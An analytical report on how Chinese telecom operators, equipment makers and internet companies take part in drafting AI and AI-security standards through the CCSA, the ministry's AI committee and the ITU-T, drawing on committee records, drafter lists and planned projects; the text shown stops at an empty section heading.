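# How member companies of the China Communications Standards Association take part in drafting AI standards

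## What is the CCSA, and how does a company's proposal become a standard?

The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) is a non-profit body in which China's telecom operators, equipment makers, internet companies, universities and state research institutes draft technical standards for communications. Its committees cover mobile networks, optical cables, data centres, power supplies and now artificial intelligence, including "large models", the usual Chinese term for large pre-trained systems such as language models. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the association and approves and publishes the communications sector's standards. CCSA also publishes its own standards, and its members contribute to national ones. Who decides on a company's proposal depends on whether the company is aiming for a sector, association or national standard.

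### Founding and members

Until 1997 the Chinese government chose telecom standards projects, paid for them, wrote the drafts, and approved and published the finished texts, with its own research institutes leading the work. Zhao (2018) calls this the "monopoly period" in *China Communication Standards Association (CCSA)*, a set of training slides from inside the association. Enterprises and institutes founded CCSA in December 2002 as part of the move to a market economy. According to Zhao, the main purpose was to make enterprises the driving force in standard-setting. CCSA took over drawing up the annual project plan and writing the drafts, but the government still approves the plan and approves and publishes the finished text.

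CCSA introduced itself abroad in a letter dated March 2003. 3GPP, the international partnership that writes mobile-network specifications, circulated the letter to its partners (3GPP, 2003). In it, CCSA described itself as an association that enterprises had formed "of their own accord", with the approval of the Ministry of Information Industry, MIIT's predecessor. CCSA began with six technical committees and absorbed CWTS, the group that had until then represented China in 3GPP.

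CCSA's ties to the ministry have stayed close. Wen Ku, the association's chairman, headed two MIIT departments before joining CCSA, according to a 2021 interview Wen gave to 3GPP. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports that an MIIT vice minister set out the ministry's expectations for standards work at CCSA's annual work meeting in January 2026, and that a former vice minister chairs the association's strategic guidance committee.

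Only organisations can join the CCSA. The 2003 letter opened membership to any legally registered domestic entity, including joint ventures, that accepts the statutes and pays its dues. There are full members, associate members and observers. The Japanese telecom group NTT, for example, followed one CCSA working group as an observer, according to *Trends in Standardization Activities in China* (2015), an article from NTT's Beijing office. The general assembly of members sits above a council, a technical management committee, and the technical committees and working groups that draft the standards.

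CCSA had 338 full members in 2014 and 488 in 2017. Zhao's slides break the membership down by type under the heading 2017: manufacturers 74.55%, research institutes 8.65%, internet and information service providers 7.38%, universities 4.07%, planning and design institutes 2.80%, operators 2.54%. This breakdown probably describes 2015, because the percentages fit a total of exactly 393 organisations, which is the sum of members and observers for 2015 in the slides' growth chart. That total includes 293 manufacturers, 29 internet companies and 10 operators. The breakdown would therefore leave out the increase of 130 full members in 2017. No later breakdown appears to be public. Since many of China's AI developers are internet companies, the old shares are a poor guide to their present weight in the association.

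### Three kinds of standard

An association standard, with the prefix T/CCSA, is a voluntary standard that CCSA approves and publishes itself. CCSA was already issuing these standards before they gained legal status on 1 January 2018, when the revised Standardization Law took effect. In July 2015, the national standards administration had chosen CCSA as one of 39 organisations to pilot them. Companies have commercial reasons to take part. In a call for proposals, 中国通信企业协会 (2022), a separate association of telecom enterprises, told its members that those who start or join work on such a standard can become makers of new rules and strengthen their brand and influence in the industry. The call was promotional, but it indicates what companies hope to gain.

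A sector standard, with the prefix YD/T, is a recommended standard for the communications industry that MIIT approves and publishes. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which oversees standardisation as a whole, limits the use of sector standards in its 2023 rules, the *行业标准管理办法*. A ministry may make one only where an industry needs a uniform requirement across the country and no recommended national standard exists. Sector standards may not set requirements that span ministries or industries, and ministries may not use them to create licences or restrict competition. A security requirement meant for every AI provider in China does not fit this category well, and China's main generative AI security standard is a national one from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which is separate from CCSA.

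The national standards authorities issue national standards, which have the prefix GB/T when they are recommended. SAMR's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), the rules for national standards, sets out a longer sequence: proposal, project approval, drafting, consultation, technical review, notification abroad, numbering, and approval and publication.

| Step | Association standard (T/CCSA) | Sector standard (YD/T) | National standard (GB/T) |
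|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members, through a CCSA working group and technical committee | Members, by the same route; for AI, now through the ministry's own committee | Ministries and national technical committees, with drafters attached |
| Project approval | CCSA's technical management committee | MIIT | National standards authorities |
| Drafting and comment | CCSA members | CCSA members; for AI, members of the ministry's committee | Drafting organisations under a national technical committee |
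| Approval and publication | CCSA, after review by its technical management committee | MIIT | National standards authorities |

### From proposal to publication

A project starts when a member brings a proposal to the working group that covers the subject. The group discusses whether the standard is needed and what it should cover, and the technical committee above it passes on the proposals it supports. For association standards, the technical management committee then decides which proposals to approve. CCSA (2025) reported in its June newsletter that this committee considered 69 proposals for association standards at a meeting on 9 May 2025 and approved 60. The approved proposals came from the secretariat, two special task groups and eight technical committees, including TC8, which covers network and data security. After approval, CCSA issues the project plan and drafting can begin. At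 the same meeting, the technical management committee backed a proposed committee on industrial internet equipment, but the decision went to the council because new committees need a higher level of approval.

An approval rate of 87% is high, and so was the rate in 2014, when CCSA approved 40 of the 44 proposals for association standards it considered, according to the NTT article. Either the working groups and technical committees filter out weak or unwelcome proposals before this stage, or few proposals meet serious resistance. CCSA gave no reasons for the nine it did not approve in May 2025, and without the working groups' records there is no way to tell who objected to what.

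Once the plan is out, the drafting organisations write a text, circulate it for comment and revise it. The technical committee reviews the result and sends up a draft for approval. The technical management committee then examines association standards a second time, and CCSA publishes them. In July 2024, for instance, CCSA (2024) released 40 association standards in a single notice, to take effect that October. Thirteen of them were joint publications with the China Advertising Association. Another, T/CCSA 540-2024, is a guide to evaluating the robustness of AI-based biometric recognition. CCSA only "recommends" that organisations adopt them. Members have more say on this route than on any other because no ministry signs off at any stage.

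MIIT issues the project plans for sector standards and decides whether to approve the drafts that CCSA committees complete. In its first plan of 2025, *2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划*, the ministry ranked priority projects with one to five stars and asked for standards that serve its industrial strategy as well as market demand. In its priorities for the year, *2025年工业和信息化标准工作要点*, it also set a target of at least 1,800 sector standards across all the industries it supervises. Sector standards used to make up most of CCSA's work. Of the 465 drafts the association completed in 2014, 379 were for sector standards, 17 for association standards and 9 for national standards, and the other 60 were research reports.

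National projects involve more organisations. MIIT's *2025年第五批推荐性国家标准制修订计划* (2025), a draft plan for recommended national standards that the ministry put out for comment in May, lists a responsible department, a technical committee and the main drafting organisations for each project. The first entry, on safety monitoring of reservoir banks, gives two companies 18 months to do the work. It is unrelated to AI or CCSA, but it shows that the main drafters are already named while the project is still only planned. A company that waits for the public consultation on the draft standard will therefore be commenting on text that others have already written.

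### CAICT, member and ministry institute

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a CCSA member, is a state research institute under MIIT and often leads drafting in the association's committees. The NTT article described CCSA's activities as centered on CAICT, along with operators and equipment makers. It also noted that CAICT supports government telecom policy and offers consulting and certification on standards.

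In 2024 CCSA also authorised CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute to verify whether database products conform to the association's standards, and by mid-2025 ten companies had received certificates. CAICT can therefore help to write a standard, advise the ministry that approves it and test companies' products against it. A membership table shows it only as one of some three dozen research institutes. When CAICT leads a draft, an outsider can seldom tell whether the idea came from the ministry, from CAICT's own researchers or from companies that wanted a standard and worked through CAICT to get it, which complicates any attempt to measure industry influence in CCSA.

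### Where the AI work sits

Several CCSA committees dealt with AI before any one of them had charge of it, and to some extent the work is still spread among committees. In 2018 the committee for internet and applications covered AI, along with cloud computing, big data and blockchain. TC8 covers network and data security, including AI security. TC7, the network management committee, looks at how operators can use large models and AI agents to run their networks, a topic it discussed with the European standards institute ETSI in April 2025.

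TC602, the association's committee for promoting AI technology and standards, dates from March 2018. It does early research on possible standards and draws in industries that use AI, such as finance and car-making. In December 2024, however, MIIT set up its own AI standardisation committee, MIIT/TC1, to write and revise AI sector standards. According to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*, the two committees coordinate their preliminary review of standards and divide responsibilities clearly. This description comes from a speech by the CCSA chairman at a joint event in July 2025, and the committees may work together less smoothly in practice.

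With this change, a company's proposal for an AI sector standard now goes to a ministry committee, while the association-standard route through CCSA seems to remain open. MIIT's plan for setting up the committee, MIIT/TC1 (*工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*), places the secretariat at CAICT, which also contributes funding. The plan reserves the deputy chair positions for experts from research institutes, and company experts join as ordinary members by invitation. The committee's scope ranges from datasets and hardware to large models and security governance. Security governance overlaps with TC8's field, and public documents do not make clear which of the two committees would handle a sector standard on the security of AI models.

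After one year, the new committee, MIIT/TC1, had eight working groups and more than 800 member organisations, including companies and institutes, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*. By then the working groups had passed 88 standards, and 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval. Wen Ku advises the committee, so CCSA still has input there. SESEC also pointed to possible competition with SC42, the national subcommittee on AI standards under SAMR, which had already developed more than 80 national and sector standards.

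### The two meanings of anquan

Chinese standards use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety, which usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security, which means protection from attack, theft or misuse. The lead item in CCSA's June 2025 newsletter was about more than 2,000 national *anquan* standards for mines, hazardous chemicals, firefighting and similar fields. In English, these would be called work safety standards. In the name of TC8, *anquan* refers to the security of networks and data.

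Chinese AI standards often don't separate the two senses of *anquan*, safety and security. MIIT's plan for its AI committee puts risk prevention, the ethics of technology, data security and information security under one heading, *anquan* governance. The word is usually translated as "security" in this field, but an AI "security" standard from a Chinese committee may cover stolen training data, harmful chatbot answers, or both, and readers have to check its clauses to find out which.

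## Which companies lead or join the AI work?

Huawei and a China Telecom subsidiary each supply a vice-chair of TC8, CCSA's committee for network and data security. These are the most senior company posts on public record in the association's security work. China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom, Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all have people on MIIT/TC1, the AI committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but state research institutes come first in the lists of drafters. China Mobile's projects are fairly well documented, but little is on record about China Unicom or Tencent beyond their committee seats.

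### The TC8 plenary of November 2025

Tianyi Security Technology, China Telecom's security subsidiary, hosted TC8's 33rd plenary in Suzhou from 21 to 24 November 2025. CCSA (2025) reported in its December newsletter that more than 250 representatives attended from research institutes, operators, equipment makers, security firms and internet companies. Fang Binxing, the committee's chair and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, took part.

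Liu Ziqian, the vice-chair from Tianyi Security, called 2025 the first year of AI use at scale and argued that companies can no longer treat AI security as optional. Liu said that risks grow more complex as technologies are combined. Security probes had found exposure widening across the cloud stack, from rented computing power through platforms, data services and models to finished applications. Liu proposed a layered defence that combines early warning, technical detection and emergency response. As a security company, Tianyi has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although Liu's diagnosis may still be right.

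Huawei's vice-chair, Feng Yunbo, is chief technology officer for cybersecurity and privacy protection in the company's China region. Feng gave a talk on international cybersecurity standards in general, comparing the main standards bodies and analysing the competition between the United States and Europe in this field. The bodies included the security groups of ISO/IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the internet engineering body IETF, Europe's ETSI and the US institute NIST. Feng made five recommendations for China's part in international standards work, including top-level strategic planning and better operating mechanisms.

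During the plenary, nine working groups, task groups and subgroups reviewed 100 or more draft standards, accepted over 30 project applications and moved nearly 20 drafts to the approval stage. These totals cover all of TC8's work, including telecom fraud and connected-car security. CCSA did not say how many of the drafts concerned AI or which companies had proposed them. The vice-chairs' posts and speeches show that China Telecom and Huawei have a prominent role in the committee, but they don't link either company to a particular AI security requirement.

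CCSA did name the proposers of one decision at the previous plenary, held in Harbin in July 2025. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and CAICT, a state institute, applied to set up a subgroup on "zero trust", an approach to network security that checks every request for access, even from users already inside the network. TC8 agreed, as CCSA (2025) noted in its August newsletter.

### Company seats and projects in MIIT/TC1

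The ministry's committee began with 41 members. Feng, in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members on new China AI standards committee*, identified four of the company members by name:

- Baidu: Ma Yanjun, general manager of the AI technology ecosystem
- Alibaba: Zhu Hongru, vice-president for standardisation in the cloud unit
- Tencent: Jiang Jie, a company vice-president who oversees its AI Lab
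- Huawei: You Fang, director of the standardisation department

The article also listed China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, Alibaba's fintech affiliate Ant Group, the chip designer Moore Threads and the carmaker Changan. TechNode added the robot maker Unitree. MLex's *China's MIIT forms AI-standardization committee with industry leaders* (2024), a summary of the ministry's announcement, confirmed that the operators and the largest technology companies are members. Together the three accounts name 13 companies. None lists all 41 members, so ZTE may have a seat even though it is not named.

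Of the four named people, Zhu and You appear from their titles to work on standards full time, while Ma and Jiang come from the business and research sides of AI. The public accounts do not list any of the company members as an officer of the committee. The chair is Zheng Zhiming, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee's membership is much wider than the 41 seats. A company could have real control over a text by heading a working group, but SESEC's account of the committee's first year does not name the heads of these groups.

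A more detailed guide to who does the drafting is the plan for sector standards that MIIT put out for comment in March 2025. It assigns 27 AI projects to MIIT/TC1, besides five on humanoid robots, and names the main drafting organisations for each. CAICT comes first in 15 of the 27 lists and the Nanjing New Generation AI Research Institute in the other 12. Counting subsidiaries with their parent, the eight companies appear as follows:

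| Company | AI projects joined, of 27 |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 18 |
| Huawei | 18 |
| China Mobile | 16 |
| ZTE | 13 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 12 |
| China Unicom | 10 |
| China Telecom | 9 |
| Tencent | 0 |

The organisation listed first did not necessarily write most of the text. But the ministry does not always list institutes first. In the same plan, steel and engineering companies are listed first for most projects on AI in steelmaking, which belong to another committee, as are companies for three of the five humanoid robot projects. So in the general AI projects, it seems that either research institutes kept the lead or companies were content to let them have it.

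The 27 projects include work on digital humans, software testing, agent platforms and running large models. None has the word *anquan* (security or safety) in its title. The counts are therefore good evidence of which companies take part in AI standards, but very weak evidence of who shapes AI security requirements.

### The operators

China Mobile has the fullest record of the three. In September 2025 it took the lead, with CAICT, in a study of home service robots. CCSA (2025) reported in its October newsletter that more than ten manufacturers and technical bodies joined them. A joint working group of CCSA and the household appliance association had approved the study, a research project that may or may not become a standard. China Mobile's research institute also showed a prototype of a communications network for AI agents at a CCSA seminar in July 2025. The ministry's March plan lists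 the company second, after CAICT, in a project on platforms for "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of input to a few specialised parts of the model.

China Telecom's strongest position is vice-chair of TC8. It also led two of the network standards that CCSA described in October 2025, one on testing the controllers that steer internet traffic and one on detecting faults in public networks. Neither is an AI standard, although the working group that reviewed the controller standard is called the group for overall networks and AI applications. A company listed in the records of a group with "AI" in its name may therefore not be working on AI.

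There is little public information about China Unicom's part in the AI work. The company has a seat on MIIT/TC1, appears in ten of the ministry's 27 lists and helped draft a sector standard on scheduling computing power across networks, which China Mobile, CAICT, ZTE and Huawei led. No AI project led by China Unicom appears in the March plan or in CCSA's newsletters for August and October to December 2025.

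### The equipment makers

Operators and equipment makers lead the drafting of conventional networking standards. Huawei was among the named leaders of three drafts that CCSA reported in October 2025, on computing-power scheduling, traffic controllers and fault detection, and ZTE was among the leaders of two of them. CAICT shared the lead on only one. This differs sharply from the 27 AI projects. Part of the reason may be that network standards describe equipment these companies build and run, so an institute could hardly write them alone. However, large models are just as much company products, and institutes lead the drafting of those standards.

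Besides holding posts in TC8 and MIIT/TC1, Huawei gave a talk at the July 2025 seminar on technical trends and standards for the protocols AI agents use to communicate. The ministry's plan lists Huawei first among the companies, after the two institutes, for a project on technical requirements for "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The plan does not describe how the drafters divided the work, so Huawei's share is unknown.

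ZTE holds the same place in two projects, one on agents for data analysis and one on the services that agents provide. CAICT (2026) reported that ZTE also joined the discussion of a draft standard on the security of AI terminals, such as phones, at a CCSA meeting in April 2026. CAICT's own laboratory had written the draft. ZTE is not listed in these records as holding a CCSA committee post in AI or AI security, but it may still hold one, since CCSA's newsletters name only the officers who spoke or presided.

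### The internet companies

Baidu takes part in as many projects in the ministry's plan as Huawei, and in three of them it comes second only to CAICT. Those three cover running large models on small local devices, pooling different kinds of chips, and software frameworks for training, all core technologies for a company that develops its own models. CCSA's newsletters for August and October to December 2025 do not mention Baidu, so its documented role in AI standards is in the ministry's committee.

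Alibaba Cloud appears in 12 of the ministry's lists and is listed directly after CAICT in a project on platforms for digital humans. Ant Group joins many projects in its own name, so counting only Alibaba Cloud understates the Alibaba group's presence. Alibaba's most clearly documented leading role on large-model security is at the ITU, outside China.

Tencent has a vice-president on MIIT/TC1 but is not among the drafters of the 27 projects. In September 2025, representatives of Tencent and Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, spoke on AI in marketing at a joint working group of CCSA and the China Advertising Association. The group's head came from CAICT, according to CCSA's November newsletter (CCSA, 2025). By then the group had published 21 standards in five years and had 11 more in progress, some of them on AI marketing, but CCSA did not say who drafted them. Tencent also commented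 on the AI terminal draft in April 2026. Speaking at a meeting and commenting on another body's draft are forms of participation, but neither amounts to leading a project.

### The same companies at the ITU

Several of these companies also submit proposals on AI security to Study Group 17, the security group of ITU-T. ITU-T is the standards arm of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and its members include companies as well as governments. Each ITU-T proposal lists the organisations that submitted or support it, which makes ITU-T's records more useful than CCSA's in this respect. None of the proposals below lists CCSA as a sponsor.

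Alibaba leads X.LLMCC, the work item with the most detailed public text. Alibaba, CAICT and the phone maker vivo made the original submission, ITU-T's *Proposed new work item on X.LLMCC* (2025). At their December 2025 meeting in Geneva, Study Group 17's experts agreed to take it up. ITU-T's *Proposal for new work item X.LLMCC* (2025) lists three editors from Alibaba, one from CAICT and one from vivo, as well as promises from ZTE and the phone maker OPPO to contribute. The editors aim to finish in December 2027.

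X.LLMCC is about confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated in protected hardware while a processor is working on it. Under the draft, a customer checks cryptographic evidence of what hardware and software a remote machine is running before sending it training data. The keys that unlock the data or the model become available only if the check succeeds. The draft applies similar protection to users' prompts and to documents that a model retrieves while answering.

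Alibaba is helping to write guidelines for a technology it sells. The proposal lists Alibaba Cloud's service among existing products of this kind, alongside those of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia. However, the draft calls for evidence that works across different makers' hardware, which would make it harder to tie customers to one supplier. It is too early to say whose products the final text will suit best.

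China Mobile is behind the three other proposals on large models and AI security, twice with CAICT and once alone:

- X.scm-llm deals with leaks, theft and corruption of data when companies develop and use large language models. China Mobile and CAICT are the supporting members in ITU-T's *Security control methods for data of large language models* (2026), which gives early 2028 as the target date.
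- XSTR.AI-GSB would be a technical report on how to build security benchmarks, or standard tests, for foundation models. CAICT and China Mobile submitted it in November 2025, as ITU-T's *Proposal on draft new work item Technical Report XSTR.AI-GSB* (2025) records. The record covers the submission and not the group's decision.
- XSTR.se-ai is a technical report on evaluating the security of AI used in information and communications technology. China Mobile was the only source of its fourth revised text, which it submitted for agreement in November 2025, according to ITU-T (2025).

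The other operators also take part. China Telecom was the source of ITU-T's *1st Revised text for XSTR.sem-AIA* (2026), on methods for evaluating the security of AI agents. China Unicom supplied one of the four contacts for the expert group that accepted X.LLMCC, alongside people from China Mobile and from Korean and Japanese research institutes. This role is administrative and does not make China Unicom a sponsor of the proposal.

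These ITU records name the companies involved in security work that CCSA's newsletters report without company names. They also show CAICT working with the companies again, on three of the four proposals from Alibaba and China Mobile. However, the companies' roles at the ITU are not reliable evidence of their roles in CCSA. A company that leads a proposal in Geneva may have brought the idea from a Chinese committee or may be trying it abroad first, and the ITU documents do not show which.

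### The national task force of July 2023

Press reports from 2023 that seem to show Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei already leading China's large-model standards refer to a national task force, which is separate from CCSA and predates MIIT/TC1 by more than a year. Organisers announced the task force on 7 July 2023, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, to draft national standards for testing large models. *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort to Draw Up LLM Standards* (Liao, 2023) reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Group convened it under the guidance of the Standardization Administration.

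Liao's headline names three companies as leaders. Wang (2023), in *Large scale model testing standard set for China*, reports that a Shanghai AI innovation centre led the task force, with six companies as joint leaders below it: Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, the security company 360, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile. Wang's list is probably the better guide, since it includes all three companies in the headline. Joint leader was a formal role in the task force, more senior than that of a drafter in the ministry's later plan, but it gave none of the six a post in CCSA.

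## What do the drafter lists of AI security standards show?

Companies outnumber state institutes and universities on the drafter lists of three recent Chinese AI standards, but a state institute or an association comes first on each list. None of the three is a CCSA standard. Public announcements of CCSA's association standards and of communications sector standards omit the drafters. The closest available evidence therefore comes from two national committees, another association and the ministry's plan for future sector standards.

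### Where the names appear and what their order means

A standard's foreword names the committee that proposed the standard and the body that administers it, followed by the drafter list, which gives the drafting organisations and then the main individual drafters. TC260 both proposed and administers the national generative AI security standard, so readers cannot tell from the foreword whether a company had the idea for it.

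Neither the three forewords nor the ministry's plan contains a rule that the first organisation listed is the lead drafter and the rest are ranked, and the lists only partly support that reading. *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), a national standard on evaluating large models (GB/T 45288.2-2025), has 77 drafting organisations. The 51st to the 71st are, with one exception, in alphabetical order by Chinese pronunciation, so their positions can't reflect how much each organisation did. The top of the list is not alphabetical, so somebody probably decided who should come first.

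First place in a drafter list may go to whoever runs the project. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a state institute, manages 11 of the AI projects in MIIT's March 2025 draft plan for sector standards and is listed first in nine of them. CESI also takes part in eight steel projects that belong to another committee, and it is listed last in all eight. Similarly, CAICT, which MIIT named as host of MIIT/TC1's secretariat, is listed first or second in all 27 of that committee's general AI projects. But an institute may also do more of the work in its own field, so first place could reflect both.

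A ministry plan lists a standard's drafters at the start of the project, while the standard's foreword lists them at the end. The March 2025 plan has a column for "main drafting organisations" but does not mark a leader. The plan was a draft for comment, and it allowed 12 months for each project, during which organisations could join or drop out. A company listed high up in the plan was involved early, but only the foreword can confirm that it stayed.

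### The CCSA standards without public lists

Four standards on AI security show what the announcements contain:

- T/CCSA 540-2024 is the association's guide on AI-based biometric recognition, which CCSA (2024) announced with a summary of its contents.
- YD/T 4994-2024 covers personal information in AI applications on mobile devices and sets out the duties of each party in the supply chain. It appears in *140项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, a table of 140 sector standards.
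- YD/T 6931-2026 sets requirements for services that detect AI-generated images. Its entry is in *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, a similar table of 91 standards.
- YD/T 7117-2026 deals with the security of federated learning, in which several data holders train a model together without pooling their data. It is one of the standards in *54项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*.

The entries give each standard's number, title and scope, but not its drafters. The entries for the sector standards also omit the committee, so the two from 2026 may come from CCSA or MIIT/TC1. Anyone with the full texts could count the drafters named in the forewords, which would be better evidence than the substitutes below.

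There would be few forewords to count, because the two tables from 2026 contain 23 standards whose titles begin with "artificial intelligence" and, judging by their titles, only the two above are about security. It is also too early to compare planned drafters with final ones, since none of the 27 projects in the March 2025 plan is in either table under its planned title.

### One list in full

The best substitute is GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on the security of generative AI services. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It comes from TC260, not CCSA, and its foreword lists 41 drafting organisations. The table below sorts them by main business and counts subsidiaries with their parent, so Huawei Cloud counts as an equipment maker and China Telecom's security company as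 an operator.

| Group | Organisations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State institutes and laboratories | CESI, the internet emergency centre CNCERT/CC, Zhongguancun Laboratory, Shanghai AI Innovation Center, the certification centre CCRC, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an industrial information security centre, the police ministry's Third Research Institute, State Information Center | 10 | 24.4% |
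| Universities | Zhejiang, Fudan, Beihang, Peking, Henan Science and Technology, Political Science and Law, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua | 8 | 19.5% |
| AI developers | iFlytek, DeepSeek, ModelBest, RealAI, LuxiTech, 01.AI, MiniMax | 7 | 17.1% |
| Internet companies | Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Kuaishou, Ant, NetEase, Beike | 6 | 14.6% |
| Equipment and chip makers | Huawei Cloud, Lenovo, OPPO, Enflame | 4 | 9.8% |
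| Security vendors | Qihoo (360), Sangfor, Topsec | 3 | 7.3% |
| Operators | China Mobile, China Telecom | 2 | 4.9% |
| Company, business unclear | Guangzhou Dongyue | 1 | 2.4% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, RealAI and China Telecom's subsidiary could both count as security vendors. Reclassifying them would change the sizes of the small groups but not the overall split of 23 companies (56%) to 18 institutes and universities (44%).

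The first six names on the list are all institutes or universities, with CESI first and CNCERT/CC second. Baidu is seventh, followed by Alibaba Cloud, Kuaishou and Huawei Cloud. Companies hold nine of the first 20 places and 14 of the last 21, and China Telecom's subsidiary is last. If the order near the top is meaningful, companies rank lower than their numbers would suggest.

The state institutes are also a mixed group. According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of generative AI services, as well as testing and evaluation. A certification centre and a police research institute are likely to care more than a university laboratory about how easily an official can check a requirement.

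A company share of 56% is low compared with CCSA's membership, about 84% of which was manufacturers, operators and internet companies in the last public breakdown. A company majority on a CCSA drafter list would therefore be normal and no sign of unusual influence. A list with only half its names from companies would be more surprising, because it would mean that institutes and universities had joined far more often than their share of the membership suggests.

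### Other lists from outside CCSA

GB/T 45288.2-2025, the standard on evaluating large models, comes from SAC/TC28, the national committee for information technology. It mainly covers how to measure what models can do, although one of its scoring scales covers harmful answers. The Cyber Security Association of China, a separate body from CCSA, issued T/CSAC 023-2025, a guideline on generative AI services for minors, in October 2025. It is an association standard, like those in CCSA's T/CCSA series.

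The next table counts as a company any organisation with a company's legal form, including state-owned ones.

| Standard | Drafting organisations | Companies | First name | First company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025 (TC260) | 41 | 23 (56%) | CESI | Baidu, 7th |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 (SAC/TC28) | 77 | 57 (74%) | CESI | Ant, 4th |
| T/CSAC 023-2025 (Cyber Security Association of China) | 54 | 38 (70%) | The association itself | NetEase, 2nd |

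All three shares are below CCSA's 84%. The list for GB/T 45288.2-2025 also inflates the number of companies, because some groups appear several times. China Mobile, China Telecom and the power company Southern Grid each have three entries, and the computer maker Inspur has four. Counting each of these groups once leaves 48 companies among 68 organisations, or 71%.

The other 16 organisations that drafted the minors' guideline include a court, three law firms and a newspaper. The companies range from Baidu and Huawei to an education publisher and a children's device maker. Grouping them all as "industry" hides large differences in what they would want from the text.

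The eight companies in the earlier count of the ministry's AI projects have very different records on these lists. The numbers give each company's highest position, counting only organisations whose names identify the parent company.

| Company | GB/T 45654-2025 | GB/T 45288.2-2025 | T/CSAC 023-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Alibaba | 8 | 15 | 13 |
| Huawei | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| China Mobile | 26 | 11 | – |
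| China Telecom | 41 | 25 | – |
| Tencent | – | 16 | – |
| China Unicom | – | – | – |
| ZTE | – | – | – |

ZTE and China Unicom joined many of the ministry's projects, but neither is on any of these three lists under its own name. Tencent joined none of those projects but helped to draft the national standard on evaluating large models. The contrast is greatest for CAICT, which is on all 27 of the ministry committee's lists and none of these three. How much an organisation takes part depends heavily on which committee does the drafting, so CESI's lead in the national standards and CAICT's absence from them are not a reliable guide to who leads in CCSA.

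### The ministry's planned lists

The projects of MIIT/TC1 are closer to CCSA's field, since they are meant to become communications sector standards. They are still a substitute for CCSA's own projects, because they belong to the ministry's committee and the drafters named are only planned. The project on "agentic" AI has nine drafters. Two are institutes (22%), the Nanjing New Generation AI Research Institute and CAICT, in that order. The others are three internet companies (Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Ant, 33%), two operators (China Mobile and China Unicom, 22%) and two equipment makers (Huawei and H3C, 22%). There are no universities or security vendors.

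The company share of even this small list depends on how the Nanjing institute is classified. The institute's name ends in "Co., Ltd." in nine of the 12 projects it heads, including this one, so by legal form it is a company. Counting it as one would raise the company share from 78% to 89% and put a company first. The plan does not list the institute's owners. The earlier finding that institutes come first in all 27 projects therefore holds for CAICT's 15 but is less certain for Nanjing's 12.

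The lists range from four organisations to 45, with the longest for AI-based software development. The list for software testing has 42 organisations, including seven banks, presumably because they buy or use such tools. DeepSeek, which releases its models for others to download, is third on the list for a project on the maturity of open-source large models. Companies seem to be listed on standards that relate to their own business.

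Two other projects, one on the boundaries of the AI industry and one on how to recognise an AI enterprise, have the same four planned drafters, none of which is a company: CAICT, a Beijing technology centre, a Jiangsu AI society and a Shenzhen industry association. Companies could still give their views through the industry association.

Security companies and universities are rare on the 27 lists. The security company 360 is on five and its competitor Venustech is on one. Only two universities appear, once each, compared with eight on the TC260 list. Both are probably rare because none of the 27 projects has security in its title. For the same reason, a different mix of organisations might draft a security standard in MIIT/TC1 or CCSA.

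### What no list records

No drafter list shows who wrote which clause. GB/T 45654-2025 bars providers from collecting data from a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". It also requires that at least 90% of sampled model outputs be free of 31 listed types of risk. These thresholds matter a great deal to a company that trains models, but Baidu, CNCERT/CC or a university could equally have proposed them. The foreword also lists 84 individual drafters without their employers, so a reader would have to trace each person to find out which organisations sent the most people.

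The drafter lists don't record objections either. The minors' guideline recommends that voice-controlled devices made for children under eight not use generative AI services. Guangdong Xiaotiancai, which makes smartwatches for children, is one of its drafters. The company may have supported the clause, opposed it unsuccessfully, or had a ban softened into a recommendation. Its name would be on the list in all three cases. Only minutes, comments or successive drafts could show which happened.

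Some organisations may join mainly for the credit. Telecom companies' own trade association has told them that work on standards strengthens a brand, and a place on the drafter list is visible proof of that work. The minors' guideline has 54 drafting organisations but only 44 main individual drafters. Unless some people represent more than one organisation, at least ten organisations have no main drafter. These organisations may have sent comments or test results, or done very little.

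Absence from a list is equally hard to interpret. A company can influence a text without becoming a drafter, for instance by commenting on it, as Tencent did with CCSA's draft for AI terminals. Individual drafters can also carry ideas from one document to another. Nine names on the minors' guideline match names among the individual drafters of GB/T 45654-2025, and the guideline repeatedly refers providers to that standard. If these are the same people, as seems likely, they could bring a rule that their employer helped shape in one committee into another, even if the employer is missing from the second list.

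## Do the companies change what the standards require?

Companies probably do change details of Chinese AI security standards, but no public document links a changed clause in a CCSA standard to the company that requested it. At a CCSA meeting in April 2026, eleven named companies commented on a draft for phones and other devices that run AI, but outsiders cannot yet trace their requests to changes in a later text. The national standard on generative AI, which comes from TC260 rather than CCSA, has a public draft and a final version, and some requirements became looser between the two while others became stricter.

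### How companies get in, and where the state can step in

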